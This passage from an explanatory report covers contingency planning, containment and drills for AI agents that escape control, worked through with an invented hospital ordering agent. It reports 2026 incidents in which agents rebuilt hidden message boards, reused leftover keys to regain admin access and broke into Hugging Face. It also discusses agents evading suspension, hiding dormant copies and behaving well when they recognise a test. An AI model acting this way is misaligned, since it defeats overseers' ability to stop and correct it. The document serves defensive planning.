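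Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power or communications across a country, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. He would require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level. But he concedes that verification may not come quickly, and that officials may need a default in case they can't reach the people who control the infrastructure. He also leaves room for automatic triggers with extreme thresholds if loss of control has already prevented people from responding effectively. Such a trigger would need an extraordinarily low false-alarm rate, and there is no record of real cases from which to measure it.

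## What should the contingency plan contain?

A contingency plan only helps if people can carry it out before anyone is hurt. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, therefore recommends that organisations deploying an agent specify from the start how they will recover and how long recovery can acceptably take.

### Is the plan fast enough?

The central test is a sum:

detection + decision + shutdown + restored service < time to harm

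Detection is the time from the start of the failure until somebody notices it. The decision stage ends when somebody orders a stop, and the shutdown stage ends when the agent and everything it started have stopped. Restored service is the time it then takes to resume the essential work, usually through the fallback. A ward without medicines is no safer until a delivery arrives, but this last stage is easy to forget because the incident seems to be over once the agent is off.

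In the hospital case, we assume each hospital's stock lasts 72 hours after the sub-agent starts diverting deliveries. This figure and the others for the hospital group in this section are invented.

| Stage | Original plan (hours) | With an hourly stock check (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 | 1 |
| Decision | 6 | 6 |
| Shutdown | 2 | 2 |
| Restored service | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 80 | 57 |
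| Time left before harm | None (8 hours too late) | 15 |

The original plan fails even if everybody follows it perfectly. An instant decision would only reduce the total to 74 hours, and an instant shutdown to 78. Besides detecting the failure sooner, the group could get the fallback running in less than 40 hours or hold more than 80 hours of stock. It could also start the fallback as soon as somebody notices the problem, without waiting for the shutdown. That change would reduce the original total to 72 hours, which leaves no margin, or to 49 hours if combined with the hourly check.

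The hourly check has to use barcode scans at the pharmacy door, not the agent's own stock figures, or detection may still take a day.

A single figure of 72 hours also doesn't account for differences between medicines. If a hospital has only 12 hours' supply of one urgent drug, the improved plan is far too slow, because detection, decision and shutdown would take nine of those hours. The group should run the test separately for each urgent medicine and let wards order them by telephone as soon as the check finds a shortage.

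Business-continuity planners do something similar when they set a maximum tolerable period of disruption for each activity and a shorter target for restoring it. But many of their plans are for fires, floods and power cuts, which people notice immediately. With an AI agent, a third of the available time can pass before anyone notices a problem, as in the original plan. Late detection can also make the later stages harder. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

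### The steps, from containment to review

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on responding to cyberattacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a complete rewrite of the 2012 version, which treated incident response as a separate job for a specialist team. Recovery usually took a day or two then but now often takes weeks or months, so the new version makes incident response part of an organisation's everyday risk management.

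The guidance defines an incident partly as something that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", and all its examples involve an attacker, so a hospital's staff might hesitate to declare an incident when their own agent uses access they gave it. But the definition also covers violations of an organisation's security policies. If the hospital group's security policy forbids agents to act after a suspension, a transfer made after that point counts as an incident, and staff can start the response without debating whether anyone attacked them.

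The hospital group's plan could have six steps:

| Step | What staff do | When the step is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Cancel the access of the agent and its sub-agents, and freeze waiting transfers | Door scans show that no stock is moving without a person's approval |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, the agent's instructions and its stored memory | The copies are on a system the agent could never reach |
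| Move to the fallback | Order by telephone, starting with urgent medicines | Every hospital has received its urgent medicines |
| Remove the cause | Correct the stock figures and close the gap that kept the sub-agent running | A test suspension stops every sub-agent |
| Restore in steps | Return permissions to the agent gradually | The agent has passed each stage under supervision |
| Review | Record what happened and change the plan | Somebody has tested the changes |

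The first three steps should overlap, with different people responsible for each. IAPP advises dealing with the immediate damage before stopping the system. That order is right for a patient who needs a medicine now, but stock will keep leaving until somebody cuts off the agent's access, so one person should find the medicine while another cancels the access.

#### Containing an agent and its sub-agents

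*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists four containment steps: revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and taking snapshots of the environments it runs in. Planners can easily forget to freeze the queues, but a transfer already waiting in one may go ahead after the agent has stopped.

Staff may need to stop each sub-agent separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme in which cancelling one authorisation also invalidates every credential derived from it. The scheme wouldn't require the agent's cooperation, but a cancellation would take effect only when it reached the organisation the agent was dealing with. A supplier that updated its records once a day could accept unauthorised orders for almost a day.

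*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly because they cap the worst-case loss even if revocation comes late. If the sub-agent's credential lasted one hour and only a person could renew it, the sub-agent would stay active for at most an hour after a failed suspension.

Shared credentials make containment harder. OpenAI says that before July 2026, many of its research workloads used the same login for the software service that agents turned into a message board. If the hospital's agent shared a login with the ward scanners, cancelling the login would stop the scanners too, so staff would hesitate to do it. Each agent and sub-agent therefore needs its own login.

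#### Keeping evidence

*SoK* recommends preserving an agent's conversation history, the documents it retrieved and snapshots of its memory, as well as ordinary logs. Staff should copy these before anyone restarts the agent, because a restart may erase them. They should also keep the agent's own reports, but investigators should rely on door scans and access logs to establish what it did. The supplier will hold some of the evidence, so the contract should specify how long the supplier keeps it and how quickly the hospital can get it.

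Collecting evidence should not delay containment. Nelson and colleagues discuss letting an attacker continue in an isolated environment to learn more, but warn that the attacker could use the delay to gain more access or compromise other systems. A hospital has little reason to take that risk with a misbehaving agent.

#### Removing the cause

Stopping a harmful action does not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they work, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the faulty item and repairing whatever the agent derived from it. If the hospital's agent had planned next month's orders from wrong stock figures, correcting the figures would not fix the planned orders. Staff would have to find everything based on the error, test whether the error still affected anything, and state what they couldn't check.

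Material that agents leave behind in a system can also restart an incident. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared service. The later agents ran on a different model, so stopping the original model would not have prevented this.

For each outside supplier, the plan should list whom to call and whether the supplier's service can cancel a request, prevent duplicates or report whether a request went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that services differ in these abilities. If the connection fails during an order for medicine, the purchase may already be complete. A clerk who repeats the order could buy the medicine twice, and one who assumes it succeeded could leave a ward with none. A refund can reverse some purchases but not the disclosure of private data.

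The hospital group could also negotiate a period in which it may cancel large orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for high-value commitments, but notes that people can reverse such commitments only at human speed.

#### Restoring service in steps

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups before using them, restoring essential services in the right order and monitoring them afterwards. For the hospital, a working agent isn't enough, because it also has to stop when told. Its return could have four stages:

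  • The agent proposes orders, but a pharmacist places them.

  • It orders non-urgent medicines for one hospital.

  • It orders non-urgent medicines for all five.

  • It orders urgent medicines and may start sub-agents again.

At the first stage, 300 proposals without a dangerous error would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1% (using the 3/n rule). That may be low enough for bandages but not for chemotherapy drugs, so the group should set a stricter requirement for each later stage. It should also repeat the suspension test whenever it restores a permission.

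#### Reviewing the response

The 2012 NIST guidance recommended waiting until an incident was over to review its lessons. The current version recommends sharing many of them as soon as somebody identifies them, which makes sense if recovery takes months. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into a test that future versions of the system must pass.

An incident review should cover the organisation's decisions as well as the agent's behaviour, from the first warning to the restart. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked its outside investigators to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That scope left out the early warnings, the first repair and the final response.

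### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

The right way to contain an agent and later end the containment depends partly on whether the agent is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and escalating measures for adversarial loss of control.

A circuit breaker is suitable when events move too fast or systems depend on one another too closely. In the hospital, a cap on transfers could stop two sub-agents that kept sending the same boxes back and forth. The transfers could resume once somebody had corrected the sub-agents' instructions.

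Escalating measures are designed for an opponent that adapts. People authorise each one deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If the hospital's agent evaded a suspension on purpose, the IT staff might first cancel its access to the stock system, then disconnect the servers it runs on, and then have the supplier block the model for the whole group. They would keep the earlier measures in place as they added new ones.

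Gruetzemacher's mildest measures stay within one facility, and an ordinary organisation can use all of them. They include automatic shutdown switches and human checkpoints for accidental incidents, and closer monitoring and targeted isolation for adversarial ones. Some of the other measures involve public infrastructure, which a later section covers.

His rule that people should remove the threat before relaxing containment applies in either case. For an accident, this may only require disabling whatever let the agents set one another off. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove because it might hide inactive copies of itself and wait for people to relax. That example is hypothetical, but finding every copy can be hard even when none has been deliberately hidden. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved by 23 July, then found another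 little-used copy, which it shut down on 29 July.

The strongest evidence for his rule is OpenAI's restart on 7 July, when OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about but not what had led agents to look for weaknesses. Responders had closed the route agents had used to gain administrator rights and removed exposed credentials. According to OpenAI, rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' message board, but only as a side effect. Testing resumed with the same very difficult set of tasks, and by the next day agents had built another message board out of folder names and were back on the internet.

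OpenAI's response from 20 July was much closer to escalation. It stopped the evaluation and then blocked it from running. It initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research workloads, and later removed the shared service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. Axios reported a month later that OpenAI was still pausing some model work.

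### When nobody knows which kind it is

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the two types apart when an incident begins. This is a serious gap for a contingency plan, because staff have to act before they know which type they face.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either type neatly. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent was exploring what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously, which sounds accidental. But when people closed one route, the agents looked for another. Responders needed to plan for that persistence whatever the agents' motives.

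The plan therefore doesn't have to require a diagnosis in the first hour. Cancelling access and freezing queues are sensible for both types. The difference matters more when somebody wants to restart the agent, so while the cause is unknown, the breaker should trip automatically but stay off until a person resets it.

Suppose keeping the hospital's agent off for five more days would cost $30,000 in extra work, and a second incident would cost $1 million. If five days are enough to find and remove the cause, waiting is worthwhile whenever an immediate restart has more than a 3% chance of causing a second incident. While the cause is unknown, the group could hardly claim that the chance is lower. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to do anything wrong.

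Staff could test whether the incident was an accident by running a copy of the agent with a simulated stock system and suspending it. If the copy's sub-agent continues whenever its old credential is valid and stops whenever somebody cancels that credential, the incident was probably an accident. If the real sub-agent also tried other logins or resumed by a different route, staff should treat the incident as adversarial. A capable agent might behave well because it recognises the test, so even a reassuring result justifies only a restart with fewer permissions.

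But a hospital should not treat every unknown case as adversarial for weeks, because ordering by hand also causes errors and delays, which accumulate. The plan should set a date by which the chief pharmacist must review the evidence and either approve the first stage of the agent's return or explain why it should stay off.

### When stopping the system does harm

If the fallback takes 48 hours to start, a full stop leaves every ward with only the stock it has on hand for two days, including wards that the fault never affected.

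A partial stop can reduce this harm. The hospital group could block the agent's transfers between hospitals, where the fault is, but let its routine orders to suppliers continue if a pharmacist approves each one. This is safe only if staff can separate the two functions and the agent isn't working against them. Staff should test the separation in advance, because the agent's software may have only one off switch for both functions.

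The group could also keep a simple program that reorders a medicine whenever stock falls below a fixed minimum. It would not order extra stock ahead of a flu outbreak, but it also couldn't delegate work or try to work around a suspension. Because the program would need accurate stock figures, someone would have to count the urgent medicines before switching it on.

Gruetzemacher proposes using a containment measure only once an incident has done about as much damage as the measure itself would do. This is reasonable for shutting down a power grid, but in a hospital it could mean waiting until patients had already suffered. It would be better to compare the harm from stopping the agent now with the harm likely if it continues.

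He also argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic measures if they know that society can cope with them. Similarly, a duty pharmacist should find it easier to suspend an agent if the telephone lines, order forms and extra staff are ready. A better fallback can therefore reduce the time it takes to decide as well as the time it takes to restore service.

The group may also need its fallback when its own agent has done nothing wrong. If a developer withdrew a model because of an incident elsewhere, every customer that relied on it would lose it on the same day. A second AI supplier would help if its product used a different underlying model. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define the responsibilities of outside providers, including what they may do on an organisation's behalf. The hospital's contract should name a contact who answers at night, specify when the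 supplier may suspend the agent without asking, and require as much warning as possible before a withdrawal.

### Can people still do the work?

A fallback that relies on people works only if they still remember how to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the rare and difficult cases.

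Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

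The doctors were experienced and the change took only months, which is worrying. But the study was observational, so something other than loss of skill may explain part of the fall. For example, the clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and the doctors may have been more tired.

Pilots have used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

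Neither study involved ordering medicines. If the pilots' pattern applies here, a hospital clerk could still fill in an order form after two years with the agent, but might struggle to judge how much to order or to notice an implausible stock figure. Checking that staff know where the forms are would not reveal this problem. Staff should have to work out an order from a real ward's records, without seeing the agent's proposal.

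Loss of skill also affects the time test. The improved plan has 15 hours to spare, so the fallback can take at most 31% longer than the expected 48 hours. If staff were out of practice and needed 72 hours, the total would rise to 81 hours and the plan would fail again. The group should therefore measure how long the fallback takes its current staff, rather than rely on a figure from before the agent arrived.

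One remedy is for each hospital to order by hand one day a month, with different staff each time. This is somewhat less efficient and will cause a few mistakes, so the pharmacist should compare the orders with the agent's before sending them. Ordering by hand would also keep the suppliers' telephone numbers up to date.

Practice can only maintain skills that staff already have. If the experienced clerks leave and their replacements have only ever supervised the agent, the group will have to train people from scratch, which it can't do in 48 hours. Before it cuts the clerks' jobs, it should decide how many people it needs to order urgent medicines by hand at all five hospitals, including at night, and include their pay in the cost of using the agent.

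### What developers have published since the incidents

In the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI safety incident plan, with escalation triggers based on severity. Software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions will alert security and research staff, with the goal of doing so within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts will page staff at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

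The last rule reverses the burden of proof. If the evidence from 27 June triggered a page to responders today, OpenAI would expect them to pause the run, because the alert was clearly not a false alarm.

If everything works, OpenAI would order a pause within about an hour of the software's finding, compared with the five and a half hours that responders took on 19 July. That would be fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread over almost 13 hours. But the hour doesn't include the time before the software detects anything or the time needed to stop every agent.

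Some of the plan was still unfinished in August. OpenAI was developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answered a page. Until automatic shutdown is ready, the plan relies on someone answering the page and deciding to act.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test is fairly easy because the company already knew what to look for. For its investigation, it had specifically improved a monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A better test would use behaviour that the people who built the monitor had never seen.

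Anthropic first responded to its own incidents by suspending all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. A developer can suspend research with little risk to the public, since a test can usually wait. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use to order medicines would be much harder. OpenAI's plan of action mainly covers research, training and testing, so a deployer should ask its supplier for a separate commitment on how quickly it would warn customers, what it would switch off, and whether an older model would remain available in the meantime.

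## How are plans tested, and do drills make a difference?

The hospital group's plan allows two hours to shut down the agent and 48 hours to get the fallback running, but both figures are guesses until somebody tests them. An organisation can test a plan by talking it through, practising it on a copy of the system, or switching off the real system.

### Talking, practising and switching off

A tabletop exercise, where people only talk through an incident, takes a few hours and can't hurt a patient. It is good at exposing confusion over who does what. For example, the duty pharmacist may expect the IT engineer to cancel the sub-agent's access while the engineer is waiting for the pharmacist to ask. A tabletop exercise can't show whether cancelling the access works, because participants only have to say they would do it.

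In a functional drill, staff do their own jobs with real telephones, logins and forms, but on a copy of the system or with dummy supplies. A pharmacist, for example, might find that her password has expired, or that nobody answers the supplier's night number. Planners can also compare how long tasks take in the drill with the times in the plan.

A live test stops the real agent and makes people work without it. It can uncover faults that a test copy doesn't have, such as an old credential that exists only in the production system. Netflix made live tests routine more than a decade ago with a program that randomly shut down the company's servers during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems. US hospitals similarly run their emergency generators under load on a regular basis.

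The hospital group would have to limit a live test of its ordering agent. The group could start with non-urgent medicines at one hospital on a weekday morning, deliver extra stock beforehand and name somebody who can end the test at once. Even a successful test would be weak evidence that the plan would work on a Sunday night, or in a real emergency if the agent had obeyed because it recognised the drill.

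Live tests are also too slow to establish a failure rate. It takes about 30 trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in ten. At one trial a week, that would take seven months, and the supplier might replace the model before then. It makes more sense to run most trials automatically on a copy of the system and use occasional live tests to check that the copy still matches the real one.

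### RAND's games

Governments can't stage a real worldwide loss of control, so they depend on tabletop exercises to rehearse their response. RAND ran 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Two dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In each game, progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, outpaced governance. Players had to propose an immediate and a longer-term response.

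RAND presents the findings as the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players believed would be necessary. They are therefore informed opinions, and the number of games doesn't turn them into measurements. (Another report in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* study of economic and societal impacts, also covers 26 games. The two sets share a scenario, so some games may be in both.)

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how such a game works. It describes four earlier runs of a different scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players heard a briefing from an expert, asked questions, and then agreed on advice for the president.

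The players first heard about a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the next round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The players then reconsidered their advice.

All four groups got stuck on who was responsible. Players saw an act of war if it was China and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. The US could hardly do both, so some players looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Similarly, a hospital can cancel the agent's access before anyone knows why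 it misbehaved.

Every group also wanted to shut down dangerous systems selectively, but players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, how to reach the companies that ran them or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an agent that had taken over a machine might ignore a command sent over the network. All four groups wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for the response.

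Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that posed a risk, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

#### What players said and what they did

Players thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down selected systems. Several had held senior office, so their view deserves some weight, but nobody in the games tried to shut anything down. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four games, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The mix varied a lot between games, and in one, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad range of people, which is sensible for collecting ideas but makes the games weaker evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

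Researchers have made a few observations of how participants perform in exercises. In RAND's exercises on criminal misuse of AI with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, participants without agreed thresholds spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games about foreign influence campaigns and attacks on AI infrastructure, in which players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. These observations would be easier to use if RAND had published how long each decision took.

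A game's design also shapes its findings. The organisers of Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity in the opening round, so it isn't surprising that players asked for better ways to identify attackers. Smith and colleagues suggest a more convincing test, which is to run the scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those players made better decisions, that would be a reason to spend money on quick identification.

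Older strategy games have similar limits. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years and concludes, among other things, that AI races are destabilising. Its evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games. Rich Girven of RAND describes RAND's games as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative, which seems a fair description of both sets of games.

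### Exercises with AI companies and banks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. According to HSToday, more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, and practised sharing information and working together. CISA held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about such incidents.

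OpenAI took part in the 2024 exercise, but in July 2026 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, three days before it realised that its own agents were the attackers. Practice in sharing information couldn't have helped much, because OpenAI didn't yet know what it had to share. An exercise on loss of control should therefore include the possibility that a participating organisation is the source of the problem.

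AI companies hold their own exercises, but little about them is public. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The article, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed insiders, many of whom expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it doesn't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

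NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeat the same Axios report, so they don't confirm it independently.

The planning Axios describes is mainly about the political fallout. Companies expect a public revolt, and much of their work is educating members of Congress and preparing to influence the laws that would follow. Companies have an obvious interest in this, and lawmakers may well need the information, but it doesn't test whether anyone can stop a runaway agent. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause testing when a "kill switch" failed to stop one. Only a drill with a real switch would find that sort of fault. The companies may run such drills too, since Axios's account is unlikely to cover everything they do.

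Regulators already make banks run stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to add AI-specific ones. The committee can't compel them, and it is unclear whether either has scheduled such a test. EU rules require major financial firms to let hired hackers attack their live systems at least every three years. Those tests cover intruders, though, whereas an out-of-control AI payments agent would be misusing access that the bank gave it.

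A test across the whole sector could reveal problems that no bank could find by testing alone. For example, many banks' agents might sell the same assets in response to the same news, or a developer might withdraw a model that several banks depend on. Even a bank with a good fallback might find that its competitors had already hired the temporary staff it was counting on.

### A half-day exercise for the hospital group

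In this invented example, the group could run a functional drill at one hospital from 8:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. Staff would know that an exercise will take place but not what will go wrong. The controllers, who run the drill, should not be the managers who wrote the plan.

The controllers use a copy of the stock system and a simple scripted program that imitates the agent and its sub-agent. They don't use the real agent because the drill is about the staff, and because OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown how easily an agent can get out of a test environment. The copy can't contact real suppliers. Staff handle empty boxes, every message begins with "exercise", and one controller can stop the drill if a real patient needs attention. The controllers also switch off the feature that automatically blocks transfers after a suspension, to see what staff do when it fails.

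| Time | What the controllers do | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Start the imitation agent with wrong stock figures | Nothing yet |
| 9:00 | Release the hourly door scans, which don't match the stock records | Notice the mismatch and raise the alarm |
| 9:30 | Have a ward telephone about a missing heart medicine | Find the medicine and consider whether the agent is at fault |
| When staff suspend the agent | Show "all activity suspended" on the screen while the sub-agent keeps working | Check the door scans before reporting success |
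| 15 minutes later | Send out another transfer, and tell the chief pharmacist and the deputy not to answer their phones | Ask the senior manager on site to order the shutdown |
| 10:45 | Break the connection during an order to a supplier | Find out whether the order went through before repeating it |
| 11:00 | Hand over 20 ward requests, one of them for ten times the normal amount | Supply the medicines by hand and query the odd request |
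| 12:00 | Have a director ask for the agent back by lunchtime | Refuse until the chief pharmacist or the deputy approves a restart |

If nobody has suspected the agent by 10:00, a controller tells the staff and records a failure to detect it. Otherwise one missed sign would waste the rest of the morning. The last half-hour is for discussion, while people still remember why they did what they did.

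The controllers need to agree beforehand when each clock starts and stops:

| Measure | From | To | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first wrong transfer | Somebody names the agent as a possible cause | 50 minutes |
| Time to decide | That moment | Somebody orders a suspension | 10 minutes |
| Time to stop | The order to suspend | The last unauthorised movement in the door scans | 85 minutes |
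| Time to reach authority | The first call to the chief pharmacist | An answer from somebody who may order a shutdown | 25 minutes |
| Medicines dispensed by hand | 11:00 | 12:30 | 12 correct, or 8 an hour |

If the controllers had stopped the clock when the screen showed "suspended", they would have recorded a shutdown time of about a minute. The shutdown actually took 85 minutes. That was within the two hours allowed in the plan, but for most of that time staff believed the problem was over.

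The last row is more worrying because, if this hospital needs 120 urgent medicines a day, the team would have to work for 15 hours. The group therefore needs at least two teams on eight-hour shifts. The controllers should also count wrong medicines and wrong amounts separately, because staff can easily work faster by checking less.

A half-day drill can't test the 48 hours that the plan allows for restoring service, since much of that time depends on suppliers' deliveries. A decision made in ten minutes on a weekday morning also doesn't show that the plan's six hours are enough at night. The group should repeat the exercise with other staff and a different fault, because a repeat with the same ones would mainly test whether people remember the trick with the screen.

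### Do exercises improve the real response?

There is no evidence yet on whether drills make a difference for AI agents, but health services have practised for disasters and epidemics for decades. Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies in *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods*. They found that drills helped staff learn procedures and uncovered problems with command, communication and the movement of patients, but judged the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about how well the training worked.

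A later review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), similarly found evidence that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but much less research on whether they improve the response to a real emergency. Greater confidence is not necessarily a benefit, because participants who have practised a bad plan may follow it more confidently.

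Some of the same researchers then studied a real attack, the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Health staff who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared to respond. This is encouraging, but people who volunteer for exercises may already be more diligent, and feeling prepared doesn't necessarily mean they treated patients faster.

According to the public inquiry into the bombing, a large exercise a year earlier had shown that the police duty officer could become overloaded and that communication with the other emergency services could break down. The police didn't fix these problems. On the night of the attack, the duty officer was overwhelmed again, and the fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena.

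Better evidence is hard to get because real emergencies are rare and differ from one another, and it would be unfair to leave half of a country's hospitals unprepared for the sake of a comparison. The hospital group could run a smaller comparison by choosing two of its five hospitals at random to do the half-day exercise this quarter, leaving the other three until next quarter, and giving all five the same short surprise test in between. Five hospitals are too few for a precise answer, but a large difference in the time to stop would be useful to know.

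Existing evidence suggests that drills are a fairly reliable way to find faults. They could plausibly also improve what people do in a crisis, but this has been poorly tested. A half-day drill that uncovers a false confirmation on a screen is worthwhile even if nobody's reactions improve, provided that someone fixes the fault.

### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations often write plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that they mainly serve to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the planners themselves that the risk is being managed.

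One of his main cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. In its plan, the oil industry promised to have equipment at a spill within about five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the response took more than twice as long. A more basic problem was that the plan relied on crews recovering much of the oil from a very large spill, which nobody had ever managed in open water.

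Clarke also explains that planners make such claims sound reasonable by comparing an event nobody has experienced with one that people handle regularly. US officials, for instance, based their plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war partly on experience with hurricanes. Comparisons like this are common in planning for loss of control. The term "circuit breaker" makes a safeguard for AI agents sound dependable because electrical circuit breakers are. But engineers have tested electrical breakers countless times, and a current doesn't try to get around them, as an AI agent might.

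The hospital's plan would be a fantasy document if the group's board approved the agent because of a 48-hour fallback that nobody had timed. That is easy to fix for ordering by hand, since staff have done it before and can measure how long it takes. A claim that the group could contain an agent that was actively evading its staff would be much closer to Clarke's examples. An honest plan would say that nobody has shown this, and the group would give the agent less access for that reason.

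Exercises can also give false reassurance. If managers announce the date, put their best people on duty and choose a fault that the plan covers, the exercise will succeed. Unannounced tests are harder to rig. In 2016, New York City's health authorities sent actors feigning symptoms of measles or another serious infection into 49 emergency departments without warning. Staff failed to mask and isolate the patient in roughly one in five drills, even though the city had recently prepared for Ebola.

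The hospital group shouldn't switch off its ordering agent without warning, because patients could suffer, but it could safely test the early steps of its plan unannounced. Once a month, at a random hour, someone could call the duty pharmacist and ask them to suspend the test copy, confirm the suspension from the door scans and phone a manager with authority. This takes about 15 minutes. Staff should know that such tests happen and that a failure won't count against them personally, or they will learn to hide mistakes.

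Each fault then needs an owner, a deadline and a retest. The group should close a fault only when staff have passed the same step in a later test, not when the document has been updated. The board should see how many faults are overdue and how many have come back. Faults can go unfixed for years. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry heard that by June 2020 the authorities had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, the country's large pandemic exercise of 2016.

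Deadlines work better if missing one has a consequence. If staff still can't confirm a shutdown three months after a drill exposed the problem, the group could withdraw the agent's permission to order urgent medicines until the staff pass a retest.

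## What do laws require, and what have governments prepared?

Laws on loss of control of AI apply mainly to the few companies that build the largest models. Most organisations that use AI agents have to follow only older rules on safety and continuity, which rarely mention AI. Governments have begun to list AI among national risks, but have published little about what they would do if an incident spread beyond one organisation.

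### Duties on developers

California was the first US state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must meet extra requirements, including publishing a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to serious incidents.

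The framework also has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The focus on internal use makes sense because the AI developers' incidents of 2026 arose during training or testing. But the summary doesn't have to mention near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff traced on 27 June.

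The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

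  • somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury

  • a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm

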